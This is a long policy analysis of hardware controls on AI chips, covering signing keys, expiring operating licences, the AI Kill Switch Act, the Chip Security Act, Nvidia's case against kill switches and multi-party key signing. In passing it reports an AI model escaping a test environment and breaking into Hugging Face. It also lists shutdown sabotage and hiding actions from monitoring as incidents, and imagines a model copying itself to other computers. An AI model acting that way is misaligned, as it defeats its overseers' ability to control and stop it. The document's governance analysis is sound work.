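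The GPLv3 clause covers only consumer products, which are things people normally use for personal or household purposes, so it would apply to a home graphics card but not to a data-centre chip. It also binds only companies that use GPLv3 code, so a chipmaker can avoid it by writing its own firmware. Linux is still licensed under GPLv2, and Microsoft refuses to sign start-up programs licensed under GPLv3 because it does not want anyone to be able to demand the keys.

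Extending this duty to data centres would defeat any limit meant to bind the owner, who could install firmware that omits the limit. The manufacturer could instead isolate the limit in a small part of the chip and give the owner a key to the rest. The owner could then repair faults or keep old hardware running after the manufacturer stopped supporting it. Applying the duty only to consumer products would also fit a limit that exempts home graphics cards.

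Open designs are a better remedy for the exclusion of rivals. Any company can build the security circuits that OpenTitan and Caliptra have published, and any expert can examine them. Aarne and Petrie think an unhurried, open process would probably produce more secure chips than commercial development, in which companies rush to release products and buyers can't easily judge how secure they are. They note that such projects have little money, though governments or philanthropists could provide more.

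If five companies build the same open security block, each might still hold the key that signs the firmware for its own chips. A customer who dislikes the 10^26 limit will then prefer the company that grants exemptions most readily. Competition therefore gives manufacturers a reason to be lenient, whereas a single dominant manufacturer can use the key to overcharge. The more manufacturers compete, the more important it is that someone else also has to approve an exemption.

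Competition law can force a dominant company to share technical information with rivals, but slowly. In 1998 Sun Microsystems complained to the European Commission that Microsoft was withholding information that rival servers needed to work with Windows. The Commission ruled against Microsoft in 2004, and Samba's developers obtained the documentation in December 2007. That took nine years, more than twice as long as a generation of AI chips stays useful for the most advanced work. Anderson had predicted that such rulings would come too late to restore competition in browsers, and they could easily come too late for AI chips as well.

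A law that imposes duties in advance works faster, though it may leave the key with the manufacturer. Apple began to allow rival app stores on iPhones in the European Union in March 2024, as the Digital Markets Act required, but apps from those stores still needed Apple's signature. For AI chips, the safety rule would have to include the duty to admit rivals from the start. That duty would also have to cover whoever writes the technical standard. Anderson reports that European law tolerated standards groups only if they were non-binding, open and non-discriminatory, and he thought the trusted computing consortium failed this test, partly because its high fees deterred small companies.

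### Whether the chip matches its design

All these remedies assume that the hardware does what its manufacturer says. As Schoen warned, a dishonest manufacturer could make hardware that leaks secrets. Reading a published design doesn't rule this out, because the factory may have made something else.

Aarne and Petrie propose international oversight of production. Inspectors and cameras would watch the factories, and an independent party would test every supervising processor. Tamper-evident packaging would protect the devices in transit. Inspectors would also pick about 1 in 1,000 finished devices at random for much more thorough tests. They would feed these devices unusual inputs, check that tampering disables them, and photograph at least some of the chips in great detail to compare them with the design.

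Suppose an attacker slips 1,000 compromised devices into production. Each has a probability of 0.999 of escaping selection, so the probability that the inspectors pick at least one is:

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63

That is a 63% chance of catching the batch. Aarne and Petrie give the same figure but mislabel the formula as the probability that the inspectors pick none. With 3,000 compromised devices, the chance rises to 95%, and with 100 it falls to about 10%.

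These figures hold only if the tests expose every compromised device the inspectors pick. If the tests missed half of them, the chance of catching the batch of 1,000 would fall to 39%. Sampling is therefore a fairly good defence against a secret training run, which needs thousands of chips, but a poor one against model theft, which Aarne and Petrie say may take only one compromised device. They also want devices to be distributed to customers at random, so that an attacker could not buy the batch he had tampered with.

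Sampling cannot find a flaw that the manufacturer put into the design, because every chip will match the design. Aarne and Petrie recall suspicions that the US National Security Agency had deliberately weakened two encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. DES shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge whether a design has been weakened. Its key was too short, but around 1990 cryptographers found that some of its unexplained features made it stronger against a type of attack that had not been public when it was designed. Aarne and Petrie propose having the designers justify every choice to experts from countries that distrust each other.

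If those countries cannot agree on one design, each side could contribute its own security processor. All data would pass through both, and the device would lock whenever their outputs differed. A hidden flaw in one processor would then have little effect unless the two sides colluded. Aarne and Petrie suggest this might raise the extra cost of the security hardware from 5% to 10%. Both sides would still have to trust the enclosure around the processors.

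A manufacturer that alone holds the signing key can ship a chip that has no hidden flaw and passes every inspection, then sign a harmful update for it.

### A supplier that keeps control

Buyers have reason to fear this power even if the supplier uses it openly. A US appeals court considered a similar fear in September 2026, in a case about AI models. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic had refused to authorise the Pentagon to use its model Claude for mass domestic surveillance or lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, cancelled its contracts and prohibited other contractors from using it as a subcontractor.

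The dispute was about the meaning of a 2018 law that covers the risk of somebody sabotaging or "otherwise" manipulating a system to deny or disrupt its operation. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that Anthropic argued Congress had meant hostile states and other bad actors. Two of the three judges disagreed. They held that "manipulate" can simply mean to control skilfully, and that "deny" can mean to decline to allow. The test was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing functions the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

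Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law was about deception. She wrote that under the majority's reading, a supplier becomes a risk if it is willing and able to enforce contract terms that the Pentagon finds unreasonably restrictive. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, shares this concern.

The law is not settled. In August a federal judge in California ruled that a parallel designation under a different statute was unconstitutional retaliation. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute criticised that decision in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) for giving too little weight to the uncertainty a military buyer faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case it had lost. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive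 Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it.

The majority's reasoning would apply closely to a chipmaker with a signing key, although the ruling decides nothing about chips. A company that can decline to renew an operating licence can stop its customer from using the hardware, however good its reasons. The customer would also be more dependent on the chipmaker than the Pentagon was on Claude. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to keep supplying the model for up to six months during the changeover, whereas replacing 100,000 chips and the software written for them could take years. Nvidia publicly opposes kill switches in its chips, but a chipmaker's promise not to use a key would protect the customer less than the chipmaker not having one. An army that accepted the majority's view would want either chips that no supplier could stop or to hold the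 key itself.

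## Whether a government should hold the keys

A government that wants to limit other people's chips can hold the signing key itself, or it can leave the key with a company and pass a law that lets officials tell the company when to use it. The difference matters most when an order is wrong, or when the company defies an order that is right.

### A switch that stays with the developer

In July 2026 Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House. It would require the largest AI developers to maintain a working way to stop their systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order them to use it. The bill relies on legal authority alone. It covers AI models, not chips, so a developer could comply with ordinary software controls.

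The bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. A training run of 10^26 operations takes about 28 million chip-hours on chips that perform 10^15 operations per second. If renting such a chip costs $4 an hour, the run costs about $111 million and the bill applies, but at $3 an hour the run costs about $83 million and is exempt. Falling prices would therefore exempt increasingly capable models unless DHS tightened the definition in the annual review that the bill requires.

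The bill applies only if the developer also offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A company could train a much larger model and keep it for internal use without being covered, so the bill has no direct effect on a secret training run.

Covered developers must be able to stop the model from answering, cut off one account or all users, and shut the system down. DHS must also consider milder steps, such as slowing the system, disabling one of its abilities or moving users to an earlier version.

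The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Covered incidents include unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage. They also include a system sabotaging a shutdown, hiding its actions from monitoring, or pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident. A developer that disobeyed it could be fined up to $20 million a day.

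*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) gives two recent events as reasons for the bill. In one, OpenAI's model GPT 5.6 Sol escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The bill might not have helped there, because it excludes incidents during structured testing and models that nobody outside the company can use. In the other, according to Lieu's office, the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" to shut down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. If that account is right, the US government has already used the law to stop leading AI models, and the bill would mainly give it a clearer procedure.

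### One wrongful order under two designs

Suppose a power company uses a developer's model to write maintenance plans, and the model ignores an instruction to leave out one substation. Nobody is hurt, but the Secretary, who resents the developer's public criticism of the administration, calls this a loss of control and orders the developer to shut the model down for every customer. The Secretary could defend that claim because the bill's definition includes behaviour contrary to an operator's instruction in a context relating to critical infrastructure, but shutting down the whole model would be disproportionate.

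The model keeps running until the developer's engineers act. The developer has until noon on Wednesday to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but its request does not suspend the order. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The developer also has 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review the order. The bill does not require it to wait for the Secretary first, and federal appeals courts can ordinarily suspend an agency's order while they consider a case.

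In the meantime the developer could refuse to comply. DHS would have to give it notice and a chance at a hearing before imposing a fine, but ten days of refusal could eventually cost $200 million. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $14 million in ten days, so it would probably obey and sue afterwards. One with $50 billion takes in about $1.4 billion in that time and could afford to wait for a judge.

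Suppose the government holds the key to an operating licence that the developer's chips must renew every 30 days, and the Secretary tells the licensing office not to sign the next one. The developer has no order to disobey, and only the officials who run the signing system can refuse. When the last licence expires, the chips stop, which also halts any other work they were doing. The office could describe its refusal as a processing delay. The Kill Switch Act, by contrast, would require the developer to tell users about an order where practicable, and the Secretary to report it to Congress.

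A court could still order the office to sign, but to prevent the shutdown it would have to do so before the licences ran out. Whoever sets the length of the licences therefore also limits how long the courts have to act. If the owner learns of the refusal with 30 days left, a court could realistically rule in time. With licences that last one day, the chips could stop before a judge has read the complaint.

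A longer licence makes the switch less useful in an emergency. If a model starts copying itself to other companies' computers today, a licence that expires in three weeks won't stop it, whereas a cooperative developer could shut down its own systems within minutes of an order.

Holding the keys helps a government most against a developer willing to defy it. A run of 10^27 operations on 100,000 chips takes about 116 days, during which fines of $20 million a day would add up to $2.3 billion. A developer that expected the model to earn far more might accept the fines. The government could also seek a court order, which would expose executives to penalties for contempt, but the training would continue until somebody complied. For companies that generally obey the courts, legal authority alone looks better, because a wrongful order has to go through people with a reason and the means to challenge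 it.

### What the courts could restrain

A US agency needs permission from Congress to use either kind of power. In 1952 President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize the country's steel mills to avert a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do it. Since 2024 federal courts have also stopped deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. An agency that stretches an old export law to cover AI therefore risks losing in court, which is one argument for a specific law.

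Congress cannot grant unlimited power either. The Fifth Amendment normally requires officials to give owners notice and a chance to respond before depriving them of property, although the Supreme Court allows exceptions for emergencies. In 1981 the Court upheld a law that let inspectors halt dangerous surface mining immediately, partly because mine owners could get a prompt review afterwards. That law gave officials five days to answer an owner's request for temporary relief. The AI Kill Switch Act has the same time limit, but it lets the Secretary reject a developer's request by doing nothing.

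The Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies operate, fits badly with a licence that a chip enforces. If the holder of a licence for a continuing activity applies for renewal on time, the old licence normally remains valid until the agency decides. But the chips would still stop on the expiry date, so an owner could have 100,000 idle chips while holding a valid licence. Congress could fix this by requiring the agency to sign short extensions until it decided. The owner would still depend on officials obeying the law, since he could not sign an extension himself.

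Owners have even less protection under export controls. Congress exempted most decisions under its 2018 export-control law from these licensing rules and from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on judicial review. CNAS sees export control as the main near-term use of operating licences, so the first owners to depend on a government's signature might have the fewest ways to challenge a refusal.

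The First Amendment bars officials from using such powers to punish criticism, and the California judge relied on it when she ruled for Anthropic in August. But officials who want revenge can usually cite a security concern, and judges are reluctant to second-guess such claims.

Chip owners abroad can expect little protection from the US Constitution, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating outside the United States have no rights under it. If an American agency shut off chips owned by a hospital in Malaysia, the hospital would have to rely on its contract with the supplier or on its own government's diplomats.

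### The H20 dispute

China's government acted on that kind of concern in July 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia over the security of the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. The regulators said unnamed American AI experts had described Nvidia's technology for tracking, locating and remotely disabling chips as mature. They also cited a call by US lawmakers for tracking in chips sold overseas.

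Nvidia denied that its chips contained any such feature. The regulators' claim about the H20 rests on anonymous experts, so it is weak evidence of a backdoor. Their concern about the future is more reasonable, because the US government could order Nvidia to sign an update that added such a function after the sale. A customer who declined the update would also miss security fixes.

A location check that American officials regard as protection against smuggling would also give the United States information about where China's computers are. A licence would go further and let the United States stop them. Washington would object just as strongly if American hospitals ran on Chinese chips that needed a monthly signature from Beijing. The Pentagon has already treated control over an AI model by its American supplier, Anthropic, as a security risk, even though it has far more influence over Anthropic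 than China has over the US Commerce Department.

The suspicion also weakens the control, because a buyer who expects a foreign government to hold the key has a reason to buy domestic chips, even slower ones, that the key cannot control. The United States could reduce this suspicion by letting Chinese experts inspect the design and by limiting the mechanism to reporting, but some suspicion would remain as long as an American company alone decided what the next update contained.

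### Nvidia's case against kill switches

A few days after the summons, Nvidia published a general argument against government controls in chips. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* was in effect addressed to both governments, since it denied that the chips had such features and urged American policymakers not to require them. The argument has three main premises:

1. A control that works without the owner's knowledge and consent is a vulnerability.
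2. Attackers will find it and use it.
3. The Clipper chip proves this.

Nvidia also lists machines that contain its GPUs, including medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars. It compares a chip with a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

The first premise combines knowledge with consent. If the licensing system were published, a buyer who read the terms would know that the chip could stop. It is less clear that he would have consented if every competing chip had the same terms. In the parking-brake example, the driver might well know about the remote control and still object to it.

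Nvidia's signing key already gives the company a control over its chips that owners cannot remove, and a thief who obtained the key could sign an update that disabled the chips. If every control that owners cannot remove is an unacceptable vulnerability, Nvidia's chips already have one. But owners choose when to install an update, and a chip that never receives one keeps running. A chip with an expiring licence would stop unless the licence was renewed, so whoever issues the licences would have more power than Nvidia has today.

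The premise is most convincing for a control that nobody can repair. Nvidia calls a hardwired kill switch "a permanent flaw beyond user control" and contrasts it with Spectre and Meltdown, two accidental processor flaws that companies and governments worked together to fix. That objection applies to Petrie's embedded off-switches, whose public key is part of the wiring. A licence check in firmware would be easier to break, but it could also be corrected.

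The second premise assumes that an attacker who finds the control can use it to stop chips. He could do this with a remote command if he stole the key or found a fault in the code that checks the command. An expiring licence doesn't require the chip to have a way to receive commands. Someone who stole the key that signs licences could keep forbidden chips running, but could not use it to switch off anyone else's.

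An attacker could still stop chips by preventing their licences from being renewed. If licences last 30 days and each chip requests a new one when 15 days remain, taking the issuer offline for a weekend would stop no chips, but keeping it offline for more than 15 days would start shutting chips down as their licences expired. Each chip also has to process the licences it receives, and a programming error there could let an attacker in. The second premise therefore still describes a real risk, which designers can reduce with longer licences and several independent servers.

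Nvidia's examples from medicine and air traffic are persuasive arguments against putting a switch in every GPU. They are much less persuasive against a limit that applies only to large clusters in data centres, although a hospital may depend on one of those too.

### The Clipper chip

The third premise depends on what went wrong in the 1990s. The US government introduced the Clipper chip in 1993 to encrypt telephone calls. Each chip contained its own secret key, and two government agencies each held half of a copy. Police with legal authorisation could obtain both halves and decrypt a suspect's calls. This arrangement is called key escrow.

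Each Clipper phone sent a short block of data identifying its chip, so that police would know which key they needed. The receiving phone checked the block and refused to continue if it was invalid. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could generate false blocks until one passed. The check was only 16 bits long, which allows about 65,000 values, so a computer could find a false block that passed in a reasonable time. The call would still be encrypted, but police could not recover the key. Few people bought the phones, and the government abandoned the plan within a few years.

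NVIDIA writes that researchers found flaws that could let "malicious parties" tamper with Clipper. That is true in a sense, but Blaze's best-known attack let users escape government access without letting strangers listen to their calls. Clipper therefore shows that people can evade a government control meant to apply to them, which is a different problem from hackers taking it over.

Some of the Clipper chip's defects were specific to its design. A longer checksum would have made Blaze's attack impractical. The NSA kept the encryption method secret, so outside experts could not examine it properly, but the designers of a licensing system could publish everything except the private key. The agencies also held copies of the keys to private conversations. A thief could have used them to decrypt calls he had already recorded, possibly without anyone noticing, whereas a key for operating licences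 does not decrypt the owner's data.

Clipper is better evidence about trust. Buyers had alternatives without government access, and foreign buyers had no reason to want phones that American agencies could decrypt. Splitting the key between two agencies did little to reassure them, because both belonged to the same government. That part of Nvidia's argument holds for AI chips too, as the H20 dispute showed. But it is an objection to one government holding the key, not to every limit in hardware.

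### From a tracking bill to the defence bill

The bill that worried China's regulators was the Chip Security Act. A bipartisan group of eight House members introduced it on 15 May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). It would have required chipmakers to add location-verification technology to chips before exporting them.

Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor of the Chip Security Act who once designed chips as a particle physicist, told Reuters that he originally planned a bill with two parts, one for tracking chips and one for preventing them from starting up without a proper export licence. Only the tracking part became central to the Act. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a draft that excluded consumer hardware, postponed more invasive measures, such as slowing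 chips down, until after a feasibility study, and prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a looser version in March 2026. It would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips, to verify reliably whether smugglers had diverted them. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or something physical. Rehman (2026), a blogger who says she has no legal background, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that periodic inspections would also count, so the department could comply without requiring any change to the chips. She objects that a company could move incriminating equipment before each regularly scheduled inspection, and wants random inspections, as for nuclear sites. The criticism is sound, although "periodic" does not prevent the department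 from choosing unpredictable dates.

That same month the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The committee's wording partly meets this objection, because it limits the department to techniques that are feasible when the Act becomes law. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replied that prototypes already ran on Nvidia's H100 and that Nvidia itself had called software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop". It added that nobody could meet the industry's demand for proof at global scale without first deploying the technology.

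In November Foster added a more direct claim. He told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation. Foster wants the bill to pass, so his recollection alone would not be strong evidence.

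Nvidia's own software made his account more believable. In December 2025 Nvidia announced the monitoring tool later called Fleet Intelligence as an optional service that customers would install themselves. It would collect data about GPUs but could not change their settings. On 30 November 2026, days before its chief executive Jensen Huang testified to Congress, Nvidia made the tool compulsory for AI cloud companies outside the United States. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes the company's aim of combating "possible smuggling and diversion". The system covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and uses communication delays to judge whether they are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

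This shows that large-scale tracking is feasible when operators are honest. It is weaker evidence that tracking would work on smugglers, who would not install the software. NVIDIA offers attestation through the tool only on its Blackwell and newer Vera Rubin chips. Older Hopper chips, including the H100 and H20, can send data but without attestation, so an operator could falsify their reports more easily.

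The change also shows how a government can gain access to reports without holding a key or passing a law. Faisal (2026) writes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that the tool can track processors for US government audits. Nvidia had good reasons to cooperate while Congress was deciding what the company could sell. But a cloud company in Singapore that objects has no government order to challenge in an American court. It can accept Nvidia's terms or look for another supplier.

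### What the defence bill would add

By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Chip Security Act and two other export bills to the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed on 3 December, according to Faisal. *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) also reports his support for the package. China had already objected in July, when *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported the plan to include all three bills.

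House Republicans then published the text of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), dated 8 December. *В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай* (RIA Novosti, 2026), from the Russian state news agency, describes two of its limits on sales. Shipments of certain chips to China and Macau could not exceed half the number shipped to customers for use in the United States. The Commerce Department would also have to refuse export licences for the most advanced chips to companies in a group of countries that includes China, Russia and Iran. The report does not mention location checks or the Chip Security Act, but a short news report could easily leave them out, so it is uncertain whether the published text includes the Act, despite the leaders' agreement to include it.

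The limits on sales do not need a key, because officials enforce them before a chip leaves the country. If the Chip Security Act is included in its March form, the government would gain only part of one of the four powers over a chip. It could require that someone be able to verify where exported chips are, and the Commerce Department would choose the method. The government would not receive a key to change a chip's rules, exempt a customer or stop the chip. It also would not learn what the chip was computing, so the Act would not help enforce a limit of 10^26 operations.

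The choice of method could still matter a great deal. An inspection gives officials no technical control over the hardware. A location signal goes to whoever runs the servers, perhaps Nvidia, the government or an independent company. If chips had to wait for a reply from those servers before working, the operator could also stop them. A ban on disabling chips without due process, like the one CSIS describes, would be an important protection, provided it survives in the final law and a foreign owner can enforce it.

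Foster plans to return to his original idea with a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced GPUs, according to Newsroom America. Someone would have to verify the licence before a chip could connect, and the bill would have to name who signs the licences. If it names the Commerce Department, American owners could at least appeal to Congress and the courts, but owners in other countries would depend on a government they did not elect and mostly could not sue. Those foreign owners would have good reason to insist that stopping their chips also require someone else's signature.

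## How several parties could share the keys

A designer can build a chip that accepts new rules only when several parties have signed them, so a foreign owner would not depend on a single government. The parties also have to be independent of one another, unlike the two agencies that held the Clipper keys.

### How the chip counts signatures

In k-of-n signing, n parties each hold a key, and a change takes effect only if at least k of them sign it. Petrie and Aarne give a short algorithm for this in their flexHEG design. Suppose five parties hold keys, three must sign, and somebody delivers a new ruleset that lowers the limit from 10^26 operations to 5 × 10^25. The device stores the names of the five parties with a public key for each, and does the following:

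1. It computes the fingerprint of the new file.
2. It takes the first signature and looks up the signer's name. If the name is not on the list, it ignores the signature.
3. If it has already counted a signature from that signer, it ignores this one too.
4. Otherwise it checks the signature against the signer's public key and, if the two fit, adds one to the count.
5. It repeats this for the other signatures and accepts the file as soon as the count reaches three. If the signatures run out first, it rejects the file.

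The parties never have to bring their private keys together, because each can sign the same fingerprint at home.

The device counts names, so a party listed under two names could sign twice. A signature also doesn't expire unless the file contains an end date. If a government signs in January and its successor objects in June, the January signature still counts.

Petrie and Aarne would let the number of required signatures depend on the type of change. Three of the five might be enough to move the limit within a fixed range, such as 10^25 to 10^26, while new firmware might need four. Requiring fewer signatures would help when the limit has to change quickly. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, want regulators to be able to revise computing thresholds quickly as training methods improve. They point to the EU's AI Act, which lets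 the European Commission update the Act's threshold without a full vote in Parliament.

An update can also change the list of signers. This lets the other parties replace one that has lost its key, but it could also let three parties remove the other two, so it makes sense to require more signatures for changing the list than for changing a rule. Requiring all five would make it impossible to replace a party that has lost its key, because that party could not sign.

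### Theft and deadlock

Any k parties who collude, or a thief who obtains k keys, can impose any change. Blocking a change takes n − k + 1 parties who refuse or lose their keys, because that leaves only k − 1 to approve it. If three of five keys are required, it takes three parties to impose a change and three to block one. Aarne and Petrie write that a state needs n − k votes to block new rules by itself, which is one too few. If two of the five parties refuse, the other three can still impose the change.

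Suppose each of the five keys has a 5% chance of theft and a 5% chance of loss over the life of a chip, and that these events are independent. Under the three-of-five rule, the probability that a thief gets at least three keys is:

10 × 0.05^3 × 0.95^2 + 5 × 0.05^4 × 0.95 + 0.05^5 ≈ 0.0012

The probability that the parties lose at least three keys is the same. If all five must sign, losing one key blocks every change, and the probability of losing at least one is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 0.226.

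| Signatures required | Thieves can force a change | Lost keys block every change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 22.6% | 0.00003% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 22.6% |

Requiring all five signatures makes a forced change almost impossible, but deadlock becomes quite likely even if nobody refuses to sign.

In 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research, an academic body of cryptographers, could not decrypt the result of its online election because a trustee had lost his part of the key. The association had divided the key among three trustees and needed all three parts, according to Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025). It had to hold the election again, this time requiring only two of the three.

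The original rule was meant to stop two trustees from colluding, and a reader of the blog pointed out that the new rule allows it. Another reader recommended requiring three of five keys. Requiring three of four would also stop two trustees from colluding and would still work if one key were lost, while three of five would work even if two were lost.

### When several keys fail at once

The percentages in the table are correct only if the thefts are independent, but thieves often look for a weakness that the key-holders share. In February 2025 attackers took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, whose wallet required signatures from several people. The security firm Trail of Bits wrote in *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025), published the same day, that the signers believed they were approving routine transactions. The firm thought the attackers had compromised several signers'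 devices.

Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* traces the theft to a single weak point, the outside platform Safe{Wallet}, which all the signers relied on. The attackers got into it by tricking one of its developers, then changed what the signers saw on their screens. The signers unknowingly authorized the theft with their own keys, so the attackers did not need to steal any.

Governments signing firmware could make the same mistake, since nobody can tell from a fingerprint what a file does. Each government would need to examine the source code, compile it on its own equipment and check that the result's fingerprint matched that of the file it was asked to sign. If they all used one supplier's signing software, an attacker could again deceive them all at once.

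Suppose there is a 1% chance of a shared failure that exposes all five keys. The chance of a forced change under three of five rises from 0.12% to about 1.1%. Under five of five it rises from 0.00003% to 1%, so requiring two more signatures adds almost no protection.

Key-holders could share a weakness in their cryptography. The flaws that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 are in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. A similar flaw in a signature scheme would expose every key-holder using that scheme, however well they guarded their keys. Petrie and Aarne recommend quantum-resistant signatures. Key-holders could also use schemes based on different mathematics, so that one discovery would not break them all.

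States are especially unlikely to be independent of one another. Allies buy the same equipment and pressure each other. If three of the five key-holders belonged to one military alliance, its leading member might in effect control three signatures. An intelligence agency that can break into one foreign ministry can probably break into another. A war or a trade dispute would also give several governments a reason to stop signing in the same week. The table is useful for comparing thresholds, but its percentages are much too optimistic as forecasts for states.

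### Vetoes and votes

In Aarne and Petrie's basic design for an international agreement, the key-holders are approvers who must all sign a rule change, so any one of them can veto it. They would probably be a small number of major states or groups of states. The manufacturer would put their public keys into each device during assembly.

A veto protects each approver from rules that serve the others' political interests. But according to Aarne and Petrie, it also lets the most risk-tolerant approver largely decide how strict the rules are. Suppose the limit is 10^26 operations and five approvers would like to lower it to 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 × 10^25 respectively. None will sign a limit below the one it prefers. If all five must sign, the limit can fall only to 8 × 10^25. If three signatures are enough, it can fall to 3 × 10^25.

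This is true only when the approvers are tightening the rules. If the limit is already 10^25, raising it requires the consent of the most cautious approver. Aarne and Petrie imagine a major AI incident after which states ban all large computations and then allow particular kinds one at a time. The most cautious approver could then block each exemption, so the initial rules could matter more than the voting procedure.

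They also describe a "ratchet", under which rules can only become more permissive. The simplest way to build one is to make updates optional, since owners would install only those that gave them more freedom. Owners would never have to fear a harsher rule, but nobody could force them to install a security fix or a new restriction that addressed a newly discovered danger.

The main alternative is voting by supermajority, in which states can have different numbers of votes. Say there are 20 votes and a change needs 15. The United States and China have six each, while the European Union and a group of smaller states have four each. If either the United States or China votes no, only 14 votes remain, so each has a veto. The other two can block a change only by acting together. If the United States had five votes (n − k), the remaining 15 could outvote it.

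Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on enough votes for a veto. Without a veto, a country could face a rule that slowed down a type of chip used mostly there, or a threat of such a rule until it shared its technology. Some people might welcome this power as a check on a state that was becoming too dominant. States might even agree to it in advance if none of them knew which would become dominant, but the leading AI powers already have a fairly good idea of which state that would be.

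Small states would get little from a system in which only powerful states are approvers. Aarne and Petrie suggest giving them one collective signature. A group of 80 countries could then veto a rule as effectively as the United States could, but it would first have to decide how to use its signature. If it decided by majority, a country that disagreed with the other 79 would have no more power over its chips than if it had stayed out.

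### Licences that any one state can sign

Requiring more signatures makes a new rule harder to adopt, but it makes a chip that needs a signed operating licence easier to stop. If the licence needs signatures from all five states, any one of them can stop the chip by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest that a signature from any one of several major states could be enough, so the chip would stop only if all of them refused.

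This would help the hospital in Malaysia that cannot challenge an American agency in an American court. If its chips also accepted licences from China, India or the European Union, the United States alone could not shut them down.

But one sympathetic state could keep a violator's chips running. The arrangement would also be useless for American export controls, since a chip smuggled into Shenzhen could run on a Chinese licence. It suits an agreement in which the major powers want to stop the same people, such as terrorists, and do not want to be able to stop one another.

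Petrie and colleagues also consider requiring signatures from a majority of the governments, or from all of them, so that each is answerable to the others. This seems more reasonable for permission to do something unusual than for a licence to operate at all. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes "multiparty control", in which a frontier training run can begin only after several parties have signed. On the chip with the 10^26 limit, a missing signature would hold up one large run while the hospital's work continued.

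Nobody has built a prototype of multiparty control, and Ansari rates it as speculative. He asks what should happen when a signatory does not respond, and who should choose the signatories. Technical studies tend not to address the second question. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce international AI agreements, expressly excludes the institutions that would run them and conflicts over sovereignty.

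It would also be hard to confirm that a chip has no licence. A state can prove that it signed something by showing the signature, but Petrie and Aarne say it would probably need hardware-backed evidence from every device that contains its private key to prove that it did not. If any of five states can license a chip, all five would have to supply that evidence before they could be sure that a missing chip was not running.

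Another problem is that a licence can specify the oldest firmware version the chip may run. If one state's signature is enough, that state can issue licences that allow firmware with last year's rules. The parties could prevent this by having the full group of rule-makers set the minimum version and letting the single state decide only whether a chip may run.

### Extending the old rules

In Aarne and Petrie's basic design, owners cannot ignore an update, because the device locks or falls back to a baseline ruleset when its rules expire.

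Expiry makes a veto much more powerful. If the approvers cannot agree on the next update, everyone's chips lock, so any one of them could demand concessions before signing. An approver that had secretly found a way around the limit on its own chips would be more dangerous still, because it could shut down everyone else's by refusing to sign.

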